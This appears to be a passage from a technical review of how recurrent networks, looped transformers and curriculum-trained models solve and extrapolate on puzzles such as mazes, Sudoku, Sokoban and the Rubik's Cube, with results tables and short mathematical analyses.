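| 32-bit strings | 512-bit strings | Almost none solved | Same final accuracy, in about twice the iterations | 97% |
| 9×9 mazes | 59×59 mazes | No extrapolation | 83% | 97% |

The best networks needed about 200 iterations on the 512-bit strings. Each layer can pass information only one position along the string, and with recall an iteration has five layers. The first bit therefore cannot influence the last until about the hundredth iteration, so the 30 iterations used in training could not have been enough for strings of this length.

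The researchers then tested the networks on 100 mazes of size 201×201, running 2,000 iterations on each, which is equivalent to more than 10,000 layers. The networks solved 74 of the mazes exactly. In another 20, one pixel out of 166,464 was wrong, and no maze had more than seven wrong pixels.

Bansal and colleagues also took networks that had already solved a 13×13 maze and replaced their feature map with zeros, or with the map from a different maze. The networks with recall then solved the maze in their input again. A fixed sequence of operations would not recover like this, so the iterations seem to correct the map towards a solution from almost any starting point.

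Training does not reliably find such a procedure. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024), only two of 30 training runs of the recall network on prefix sums produced a network that scored above 90% on longer strings. The paper proposes limiting how much each iteration can magnify a small difference in the map.

### Dead-end filling on a small maze

A network that solves mazes hundreds of times larger than any in its training has not necessarily learned to search. These mazes are generated without loops, so dead-end filling is enough to solve them. This method repeatedly fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal.

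In this maze, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall. Each number is the round in which the rule fills that square.

```
#########
#S  4321#
### #####
#56   #G#
#4### # #
#321#   #
#########
```

In the first round the rule fills the ends of the two side passages. Each filled square turns its neighbour into a new dead end, so both passages shrink back towards the main route. After six rounds only the twelve-move route is left. The rule depends only on a square and its neighbours, which suits a convolutional network.

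Now suppose we remove the wall three squares below the upper passage, between the lower end of the left-hand passage and the main route. The left-hand passage becomes a loop, and every square in it has at least two open neighbours. The rule still clears the upper passage but not the loop, so the final answer is the correct route with an unnecessary loop attached.

In 2023, one of the researchers behind the later Sokoban replication independently found this procedure in the network mentioned earlier, which had the 2022 design and was trained on 9×9 mazes. The evidence was a set of pictures of the network's output over 40 iterations on a single larger maze. Positive values spread from the start and the goal, while negative values spread from the dead ends. At each junction, the network seemed to pass a value on only after all the passages but one had a value. Strictly speaking, the network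 is an optimizer because it can connect any two squares, but it can do very little else, so the researcher moved on to Sokoban to find a better example of a mesa-optimizer.

### Changing something other than size

Earlier tests of the trained 2022 maze network had changed only the size of the maze. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) also added loops, by opening each remaining wall with a set probability, and changed where the route starts. In every training maze the start was a dead end, with a single open neighbour.

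They ran the same tests on an implicit network, whose answer is the state that further iterations leave unchanged. A different group had trained the network on the same 9×9 mazes.

| Change in the test mazes | Recall network | Implicit network |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99×99 | Solved every maze, given 3,000 iterations | Nearly perfect up to 59×59, then weaker |
| Start with several open neighbours, still 9×9 | Fell from 100% to 72% | Fell from 100% to 94% |
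| Loops added | Accuracy fell sharply | Accuracy fell sharply |

More iterations did not fix the failures caused by loops or the new start positions. The failures on loops are what dead-end filling would produce. Knutson and colleagues ran their own dead-end filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and the recall network gave the same output in 98.8% of cases, including the same wrong answers.

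Dead-end filling works even when the start is not a dead end. If S in the small maze moves to the junction in the third row, the rule still finds the correct route to G in six rounds. The network, however, failed on 28% of 9×9 mazes when the start could be anywhere, and its accuracy fell as the start had more open neighbours. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the mazes it failed. They concluded that the network approximates dead-end filling under the conditions it trained in.

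They also found that, contrary to what Bansal and colleagues had thought, the recall network usually does not settle on a fixed map. On the 59×59 mazes, the map ended up alternating between two states in 98 cases out of 100, while the answer that the final layers read from it stayed correct. A program that stops the network when its map no longer changes would therefore never stop it in those cases.

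Passing a test on larger instances is therefore weak evidence of general search. The recall network passed on mazes with more than a hundred times the area of those it trained on, because its method did not need to change with size. It would have failed on a 9×9 maze with one extra opening that created a loop. A network that searched for the shortest route would have handled the loop by comparing the two ways round.

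Knutson and colleagues describe the result as possible goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted. Here the designers wanted the shortest path, but the network clears dead ends. The description fits the behaviour, though such a narrow procedure barely counts as a goal.

### Adding loops to the training mazes

The researchers then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some loops. Opening each wall with a probability of 1% greatly improved the recall network's average accuracy across the test mazes. A 9×9 maze in this format has 25 cells and 16 inner walls that could be opened, so at 1% about 15% of the training mazes would contain a loop.

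The networks trained without loops had solved much larger loop-free mazes perfectly, but the more loops the training mazes had, the worse the networks did on larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could also no longer match the networks' outputs to any known algorithm. Dead-end filling extends easily to mazes of any size but fails on loops, and whatever replaced it handled small loops but did not extend as well to larger mazes.

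Part of the decline may occur because larger test mazes also have more loops. At the same 1% setting, a 59×59 maze has about eight extra openings on average, against 0.16 in a 9×9 one, so the larger mazes have more complicated structure as well as longer routes. Even so, harder and more varied training did not produce a better search, because it helped the networks solve a wider range of mazes near the training conditions but made them generalize less far beyond those conditions. A recall network and a simpler implicit network generalized about equally well, and Knutson and colleagues infer that the variety of the training mazes mattered more than the choice of network.

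### How far extra loops can carry a network

Several recent papers study the same questions in looped transformers, which apply one transformer block repeatedly. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves why recall matters. A network that can run for any length of time has to settle in a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. For almost any choice of weights, a network without recall has only isolated fixed points, which the weights alone determine, so the puzzle can influence only which one the network reaches. A network with recall has fixed points that shift smoothly with the puzzle.

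Labovich trained one-layer transformers with up to 30 loops and tested them with 500, on tasks close to those of 2021. Without recall, no version solved any 512-bit string after training on 32 bits. Labovich's explanation is that the fixed points depend on input length, so those learned at 32 bits are of no use at 512. On Sudoku and chess, where the board stays the same size, networks without recall kept some of their ability on harder puzzles, but the best network with recall always did better. Rescaling the state after every loop improved the best score by a further 13 points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

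Of these experiments, the Sudoku test comes closest to varying the amount of search. A standard solver program needed fewer than 38 backtracks (guesses it had to undo) for each training puzzle and more for the harder ones. The count depends on the solver, as the A* counts did for Sokoban.

Extra loops can also cause errors in a predictable way. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified network to report which vertices of a graph are connected, using three loops and graphs made of four-vertex paths. When tested on two separate paths of 16 vertices, it was exactly right with six loops and wrong with fewer or more.

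They prove why. Let P be a table of numbers in which each vertex shares information with its neighbours, so that the power P^m spreads information over m steps. Let E be a table with the same value for every pair of vertices, which carries no information about the graph. Under their assumptions, the state after t loops is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

Each loop triples the number of steps. The number γ is the only thing training really decides, and training sets it slightly below 1. Three loops are too few to spread information completely, and fading the state towards the blank table E reduces the penalty for the unfinished part. That fading then repeats with every further loop. As an invented example, suppose that the part of the state that distinguishes the graph has faded to 0.9 of its strength after the three training loops:

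| Loops | Steps of spreading | Strength left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.0001 |

With too few loops, the network misses the connection between the ends of a long path. With too many, it can barely tell one path from another and predicts connections that don't exist. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work, but it can slow learning. Yang and colleagues' block never rereads the graph, so their result doesn't show how wide the range would be for a network with recall.

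Varying the number of loops during training, as the progressive loss does, also helps transformers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that this greatly reduced how much results on unfamiliar problems differed between training runs, and made the answers depend less on the number of loops used in testing.

### Recursive Sudoku solvers

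Small looped networks have recently become known for solving hard Sudoku puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned from about a thousand examples, and *Less is More* (2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network that alternately updates an internal state and a draft answer. According to the paper, nobody can yet explain why recursion works so much better than a larger and deeper network, though reduced overfitting is a suspected cause. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a later method reached 97% on a set of very hard puzzles by running several solvers and using the answer from the first one to stop.

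These scores come from puzzles of the same kind as the training set. Labovich points this out for both original models and notes that the scores do not show whether extra iterations would let the networks solve problems harder than those they trained on.

Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, tested this by changing the size of the grid. They trained the two models on 9×9 Sudoku, along with a network of their own that treats all digits as interchangeable, and then tested all three on other sizes without further training:

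| Share of puzzles solved | 4×4 | 9×9 | 16×16 | 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 0% | 64% | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 0% | 72% | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Network of Freinschlag and colleagues | 95% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

A 4×4 Sudoku is easier than a 9×9 one, so the zeros in the first column can't come from a lack of computation. The two older models had learned something specific to the 9×9 board, and they could not run on larger grids because they have no representation for digits above 9. The new network learned rules that carry over to a smaller board, but it solved none of the 216 puzzles at 16×16. It filled 52% of the empty cells in those puzzles correctly, compared with about 6% for random digits.

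That failure is harder to interpret because the reported results for larger grids used only 16 steps. On 9×9 puzzles, the new network's score rose from 16% with one step to 94% with 16 steps and 99% with 128, with no sign of overthinking. A 16×16 grid has more than three times as many cells as a 9×9 one, so the network may have needed more steps. Testing it on the larger grids with 128 steps or more would help to show whether it did.

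### Errors that accumulate with depth

Accuracy can also fall with depth when a network has the right method but makes mistakes carrying it out, as the language models in SokoBench seemed to do when they miscounted squares. In prefix sums, each output bit depends on the one before, so a network that works along the string and makes one mistake will get every later bit wrong until it makes another.

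Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, build on an analysis of such failures in language models by Dziri and colleagues (2023). Suppose that at each step a correct state becomes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong one recovers with probability at most c. If p is the chance that the current state is wrong, the chance at the next step is at least

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)ε

After many steps, the chance of a wrong state is at least ε/(c + ε). If a network makes an error on 1% of steps and recovers on 1%, a long calculation will end up wrong at least half the time. A decline in accuracy with depth is therefore not enough to show that a network was using a shortcut.

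Futuhi and Sturtevant also argue that the error rate itself grows when a language model has to reread everything it has written, because irrelevant text accumulates. They cite Shojaee and colleagues (2025), who gave language models the correct planning algorithm for each puzzle but found that accuracy still fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size.

Their own system runs a small transformer in a loop and shows it only the instruction it needs at each step, keeping the rest in an external memory. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. On puzzles with 1 to 15 disks, the system succeeded 92% of the time with instructions held out of training. Most of its errors came from miscalculating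 memory addresses. A version that stored its instructions in a simple stack, with no addresses to calculate, solved puzzles with up to 20 disks.

This shows that a small network can carry out a very long plan accurately, but the training data supplied the planning procedure step by step and included instructions from every size. Looped transformers face a related limit when they must chain facts internally. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), networks trained with more loops learned longer chains, though seven and eight loops both reached 16 links. Both experiments tested only depths covered in training, so neither measures extrapolation.

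## Curricula: raising the difficulty as training proceeds

Random play almost never finishes a long puzzle, so a network that begins with long puzzles gets almost no reward to learn from. Rubik's Cube is an extreme case, with about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions and a reward only for the solved one (*Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, 2018).

A curriculum starts the network on puzzles it can sometimes solve and makes them harder as it improves. This may simply get learning started, so that the network ends up with the method it would have learned from hard puzzles given enough time. It may also change the method. Easy puzzles could teach short-sighted rules that later training never replaces, or small steps that build up to look-ahead, as path merging does in graphs.

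An experimenter could separate these effects by training two networks on the same puzzles, one in order of difficulty and one in random order. If both learned to solve the puzzles, the planning effect and the probes would show whether the order had changed how they solved them. The main curriculum studies did not make this comparison. They counted solved puzzles, so their evidence about look-ahead is indirect.

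### Scrambling from the solved board

The usual way to produce sliding-tile puzzles of rising difficulty is to start from the solved board and make k random moves. The player can undo any move, so the result always has a solution of at most k moves. The designer needs no solver or examples of good play.

But k is only an upper limit on the solution length, because some random moves undo earlier ones. Suppose the gap starts in the corner of a 4×4 board and every legal move is equally likely. After the first move the gap has three possible moves, and one of them restores the solved board. The table gives the true distance from the solved board after up to four random moves:

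| Random moves | Already solved | 1 move away | 2 moves away | 3 moves away | 4 moves away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 100% | | | |
| 2 | 33% | | 67% | | |
| 3 | | 53% | | 47% | |
| 4 | 18% | | 50% | | 32% |

If a designer scrambles a solved board with k random moves, choosing k evenly from one to four, the board will be four moves from solved only 8% of the time and already solved 13% of the time. Forbidding moves that undo the previous one helps, but the board can still end up fewer than k moves from solved. Moving the gap around a 2×2 block in one direction puts every tile back in place after twelve moves, so seven moves in one direction give the same board as five in the other.

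A Rubik's Cube is never more than 26 quarter turns from solved, even after 1,000 random turns, so past a certain point, increasing the scramble length k does not make the puzzle harder. This is why Li and colleagues checked their scrambled tile puzzles with an exact solver.

### DeepCubeA

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, used scrambling to train DeepCubeA, which solves the cube, sliding tiles, Lights Out and Sokoban. Its network does not choose moves. It estimates J(s), the number of moves from position s to the goal, and learns in three steps:

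1. The training program picks k at random between 1 and a maximum K, then makes k random moves backwards from the goal.
2. It tries every move from the resulting position and reads the network's estimate for each next position, counting the goal as zero.
3. It trains the network towards the smallest of these estimates plus one:

J(s) ← min over moves a of [1 + J(s_a)]

where s_a is the position after move a. At first the network's estimates are guesses, but the training target for a position one move from the goal is correct from the start, because one of the next positions is the goal itself. Once the network has learned those positions, the targets two moves away become correct, then those three moves away. If the program used only deeply scrambled positions, nearly every target would be a guess plus one.

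DeepCubeA uses the same mixture of scramble depths throughout training, so strictly speaking it has no difficulty schedule. The network still learns the easy positions first, because training targets become correct near the goal before they become correct farther away.

To solve a puzzle, DeepCubeA runs a search program, a version of A*, that uses the network's estimates. The program gives each position a score of λg + J, where g is the number of moves made to reach it and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. It takes the N positions with the lowest scores, generates every position one move beyond them, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Agostinelli and colleagues tested the combination on seven puzzles, and it solved every test instance:

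| Puzzle | Average solution length | Share of solutions that were the shortest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 21.5 | 60.3% |
| 15-puzzle | 52.0 | 99.4% |
| 24-puzzle | 89.5 | 97.0% |
| 35-puzzle | 124.6 | Not verifiable |
| 48-puzzle | 253.4 | Not verifiable |
| Lights Out | 24.3 | 100% |
| Sokoban | 32.9 | Not verifiable |

All the look-ahead in these results that anyone has demonstrated comes from the search program. The network supplies a heuristic to guide it. The supplement to the paper shows how much the solutions depend on the search. The network is the same in every row of the next table, which gives results for the cube with λ at 0, and only N changes:

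| N | Average solution length | Positions generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 | 7,012 |
| 100 | 28.0 | 27,532 |
| 1,000 | 23.5 | 217,682 |
| 10,000 | 22.2 | 1,947,949 |

Even with N at 1, the program must have started down many routes and abandoned them. The cube has 12 possible moves, so following the network's estimates directly to the goal in 59 moves would have generated about 700 positions. The program generated ten times as many.

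In the supplement, Agostinelli and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the true distances, so correct targets did not have to spread from the goal. It performed no better than DeepCubeA, which suggests that scrambling mainly replaced the labels that an exact solver would have provided. Looking two moves ahead instead of one when computing the targets also made no difference, though it took much more computation. These experiments compared only performance, so the networks could still differ internally.

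When a network is combined with a search program, the success rate is a poor measure of the network's quality. *Contrastive Reinforcement Learning of Symbolic Reasoning Domains* (2021) compares DeepCubeA, trained on 10 billion cubes, with a network trained on only 10 million steps. With the same kind of search, both solved all 100 test cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random turns, but DeepCubeA's solutions averaged 21.6 moves and the other network's averaged 39.4.

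*Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) uses scrambles more directly, training a network to predict the last scramble move. Undoing that move becomes the first step of a solution. Because the number of scramble moves can overstate a puzzle's distance from solved, some of the training answers are wrong. In the earlier example, when a board is two moves from solved after four random moves, undoing the last move leads towards the goal only 70% of the time. The right move is still the most common answer, so a network can learn it from enough scrambles.

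### Sliding tiles without a search program

There is much less work on networks that solve sliding tiles without such a program. One example is the vision-language model of Li and colleagues, which chooses how many moves to make before it observes the board again. It outputs moves without writing out any reasoning.

Li and colleagues trained the model without a curriculum of random scrambles. They first trained it to imitate the shortest solutions from an exact solver, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and for progress measured by the solver. Before any training, the model solved none of the tile puzzles or Sokoban levels. After imitation, it solved 48.4% of the tile puzzles and 34.4% of the Sokoban levels. Imitation therefore gave reinforcement learning some successes to work with, as a curriculum usually does.

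After reinforcement learning, the model reached its final 60.9% on tiles and 35.9% on Sokoban. The gain on tiles came from the model's choice of when to look, because it did slightly worse than after imitation alone when it used the best fixed number of moves between looks. All these tests used new puzzles from the training generator, and none measured whether the model represents future moves, so the 60.9% could come from look-ahead or from heuristics.

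### Splitting a Sokoban level into easier ones

Sokoban levels made by people are harder to scramble, and the hardest ones need several hundred moves. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, made 10,000 easier versions of each level by keeping a random number of boxes' starting squares and the same number of targets. The walls stay the same, so what the network learns about the layout carries over to the full level. Some of the smaller levels have no solution, and the researchers did not need to know which.

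Their system resembles AlphaZero. A network proposes pushes and estimates how many steps remain. Before each push, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations starting from the network's proposals. The network trains on the search's choices only when the system solves a level, so the reward is as sparse as possible.

A selection rule decides which levels to attempt next. For each level it keeps a running average h of past results, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. After each attempt with result x, the level earns a score of

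r = (x − h)²

and h moves part of the way towards x. The rule selects high-scoring levels more often. For a level that the system always fails, h and r both stay at zero. At the first success r jumps to 1. If each result moves h a tenth of the way, an invented figure, r has fallen to 0.12 after ten more successes in a row, and the rule turns to other levels.

For a level that the system solves with probability p, the average score is

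p(1 − p) + (p − h)²

The first term is largest for levels that the system solves half the time. The second is large when the system's success rate has recently changed. In a test on a level with 16 boxes, the rule began with versions that had few boxes and shifted towards versions with 14 or 15, but it kept some of those with few boxes to the end.

The researchers worked on 225 levels that four specialised solvers had all failed to solve within ten minutes. They allowed 12 hours per level on a machine with five graphics processors, and added one component at a time:

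| System | Levels solved, out of 225 |
|---|---|
| Smaller levels chosen at random | 30 |
| Plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions | 52 |
| Plus a graph neural network | 72 |
| Plus the selection rule | 115 |
| Plus one shared pool for all 225 levels | 146 |
| Plus 3,137 levels that existing solvers can solve | 179 |

The selection rule raised the total from 72 to 115 with the graph network and from 52 to 103 with a convolutional network. This was a controlled comparison, since the rule and random selection chose from the same levels. Choosing better made more of those levels solvable in the time allowed. Random selection was itself a mild curriculum, because the pool always contained levels with only two or three boxes.

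Feng and colleagues conclude that the network captured a significant amount of knowledge about Sokoban. That seems right, but the knowledge could consist entirely of heuristics, because the tree search looked ahead at every push. They do not report how many levels the network could solve without the search. The table does not measure performance on new levels, because the 225 levels were also in the training pool and the program stopped working on a level once it had solved it. The experiment shows that a curriculum can make very long solutions reachable, but not whether it teaches a network to plan.

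### Generating harder mazes

Mead and colleagues, whose program designs each part of a maze as the player reaches it, studied mazes with keys and locked doors. In most random mazes the player can ignore the key and walk to the goal. In a few, a door blocks the only route, so the player must fetch the key first. A curriculum most needs these levels, but they are harder to find by random generation when mazes are larger.

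The level designer tries to maximise regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the player achieves. Regret is close to zero on a level the player has mastered, and on an impossible level, because even a perfect player would do no better there. It is high on solvable levels that the player cannot yet solve, so the levels should become harder as the player improves.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. One common estimate uses the highest return the player has achieved on the level, but this fails on a level it has never solved. Mead and colleagues use the player's predictions instead. Suppose the player expects a return of 0.4 at the start, 0.8 as it nears the goal and 0.1 when it finds the door locked. Ignoring discounting, the level scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, because the method treats the highest prediction as the best possible return.

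A player that overestimates its chances can give an impossible level a high score. The researchers therefore set the score to zero for any level that no player has solved in training, which also excludes some solvable levels that are still too hard. They compared curricula by how well the player did on unfamiliar levels, and their measure worked better than earlier ones with several kinds of level designer. Mazes that require a key need a longer chain of decisions, but a rule such as "pick up any key you see" would solve many of them.

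### Trees of depth one, then depth two

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, studied a curriculum simple enough to analyse mathematically. The player starts at the root of a tree where every internal vertex has k branches and one of the leaves (end points) is the goal. At each step it sees only a label for the current vertex and whether that vertex is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal, then moves down a branch or back up. Trying the same branch twice ends the attempt, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

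A depth-first search always succeeds here, and the researchers show that a small transformer with two attention heads can carry it out. One head finds the branches already tried at the current vertex and makes the network avoid them. The other makes the network go up from a wrong leaf and discourages it from going up from an internal vertex. When every branch at an internal vertex has been tried, the first head's effect must outweigh the second's so that the network goes up.

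Training at depth one teaches only part of this. In such a tree, the player always finds the goal before it runs out of branches at the root, so it never has to leave an internal vertex whose branches have all failed. On a deeper tree, a network with this training searches one lowest group of leaves thoroughly and then gets stuck. It succeeds only if it happened to choose the right branch at each of the l − 1 levels above, and Yang and colleagues prove that its success rate on trees of depth l is at most of the order of

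1 / k^(l − 1)

With k = 3 branches and depth l = 4, 1/k^(l − 1) is about 4%. Further training at depth two teaches the network to go back up from an exhausted vertex. It needs to learn nothing more for greater depths, because the right action depends only on what has happened at the current vertex. According to the theorem, the network then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on any such tree up to depth L, for arbitrarily small ε.

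The depth L has to be fixed in advance. A larger L requires the network to become more accurate at depth two, and the bound on training time grows in proportion to k^L. With three branches (k = 3), k^L is 81 for a depth of four and 59,049 for a depth of ten.

| | Proved | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Branches per vertex | Any sufficiently large number | 3 |
| Training | Exact average updates, with most weights frozen at depth two | Updates from batches of 256 attempts, with fewer weights frozen |
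| Greatest test depth | Any L fixed in advance | 4 |

In the experiment, the network trained for 1,000 updates at depth one and 49,600 at depth two. Yang and colleagues report that the results broadly agree with the theory, but they tested only twice the depth of the training trees.

Going from depth one to depth two taught the network a step it had lacked. This shows an effect of including deeper trees, but it does not show that the order mattered, because no network was trained on depth-two trees from the beginning. When k is 3, the untrained network chooses evenly among four actions, so it goes straight to the goal at least 6% of the time at depth two and 0.4% at depth four. A network trained directly at depth two would therefore have received some reward, and it might have learned the same method more slowly.

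The method is a search without look-ahead, because the player explores by moving and cannot compute the consequences of a branch it has never seen.

In one variation, the researchers made the goal more likely to lie down some branches than others. With no discounting, every policy that always finds the goal earns the same return, whatever order it searches in. With a discount factor slightly below 1, the best policy tries the most likely branches first. Each branch was 0.9 times as likely as the one before it, so searching in that order reduces the average search at depth one from 3 moves to about 2.9. The trained network learned this order, so getting the reward even slightly sooner was enough to change its policy.

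### Weighting puzzles by success rate

Designers of these curricula had to decide in advance what makes a puzzle harder, except where a rule adjusted the difficulty in response to results. Newer methods for training language and vision-language models measure difficulty almost entirely by the model's success rate. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same puzzle and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

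*PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the update from each group by a weight proportional to d(1 − d), where d is the group's average reward. For a puzzle scored 0 or 1, d is the share of attempts that succeed and d(1 − d) is the variance of the reward. This variance is 0.25 when d is 0.5, about 0.05 when d is 0.05 or 0.95, and zero when d is 0 or 1.

They add a second factor because success rates can hide a lack of variety. Suppose a puzzle has six possible answers, the right one is A, and the model makes eight attempts. It could answer A once and B seven times, or it could answer A once and spread the rest over the five wrong answers. The success rate is 1 in 8 both times, but in the first group the model has settled on one wrong answer. The full weight is

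w = 4 · d(1 − d) · √v

where v measures the variety of answers from 0 to 1. The first group gets a weight of about 0.20 and the second about 0.43.

The weight changes how much the model learns from a puzzle but not how often the puzzle appears in training. Mead and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses the same quantity to choose puzzles. It generates random levels, estimates the player's success rate p on each, and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p). This saves attempts on hopeless levels, but estimating p takes many extra attempts.

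Jeddi and colleagues used image puzzles, such as ordering the pieces of a picture or finding a missing patch. Their full weight gave better results than its difficulty term alone. These puzzles have no sequence of moves, so the experiments are evidence about efficient training, not look-ahead.

A puzzle with a 50% success rate also gets the maximum weight whether the model is looking ahead or using a shortcut that works half the time. Weighting puzzles by success rate keeps the training signal strong, but the puzzles themselves have to reward looking ahead more than using a shortcut.

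### Success thresholds for Sudoku

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026, *AdaC-GRPO*) chose training puzzles using a lower and an upper limit on the model's success rate instead of a smooth weight. They trained a vision-language model on pictures of Sudoku puzzles in three sizes, 4×4, 6×6 and 9×9, and divided each size into four difficulty levels according to the work a solver had to do. Before each stage of training, they estimated the model's success rate on every group of puzzles and picked the group with the highest rate between 0.3 and 0.8. If no group was in that range, training returned to the previous group. Training ended when the model's success rate exceeded 0.8 on every group.

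The lower limit saves attempts. If the model solves a puzzle with probability p and makes eight independent attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

| Success rate | Weight d(1 − d) | Chance of a useful group | Average attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% | 104 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 34% | 24 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 94% | 8.5 |
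| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 83% | 9.6 |

The model trained with the threshold schedule solved 58.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 42.7% for plain GRPO and 54.0% for DAPO, which discards groups with no difference in reward after generating them. The schedule's lead over DAPO was larger on the 9×9 puzzles, where it solved 21.9% and DAPO 8.6%. When DAPO first reached these puzzles, 99.7% of its groups had no difference in reward, compared with 54.7% under the schedule. That 54.7% is still high for a method that avoids hopeless puzzles, probably because a group-wide success rate can combine puzzles the model nearly always solves with ones it never solves.

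Models trained on schedules that favoured the puzzles with the most errors, or that moved on regardless of results, scored less than a fifth as much on the hardest puzzles. The researchers also tried rewarding partly correct grids, but this reinforced answers that followed the rules locally and broke them elsewhere. The box bonus in Sokoban can similarly reward a greedy push.

These comparisons are good evidence that the order of training can decide whether a model learns hard puzzles within a given budget. However, the model writes out its reasoning and began with 300 worked solutions from a stronger model, so a higher score may mean that it carries out the written steps more reliably. The researchers did not test whether it looks further ahead before writing a number.

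### When the training score overstates progress

In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a text version of Pac-Man. Their curriculum had seven stages with different mazes, goals and numbers of ghosts. Before training, the model cleared none of 96 attempts on eight unseen mazes from the last stage. At its best after training, it cleared 78. The researchers say the curriculum was needed for learning to start. This is plausible, but they compare the result with the untrained model, not with one trained on the last stage alone.

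In the last stage, some attempts began from positions saved shortly before the player had died. Like a short scramble, this starts the player closer to the end of the game. In one batch from a separate training run, the model cleared all 192 attempts. But of the 132 that began from saved positions in the last stage, 96 had at most 15 of the original 118 pellets left, and 48 had only one. Although this was officially the hardest stage, most of the practice in it was on short, easy endings.

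The model kept improving on some earlier stages after it had stopped training on them, from 91 to 96 clears out of 96 on the fourth stage and from 83 to 96 on the fifth. Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of the model on an eighth stage with 192 pellets and a different maze layout. Neither version cleared it in any attempt, although they had cleared the seventh stage in 77 and 61 of 96 attempts.
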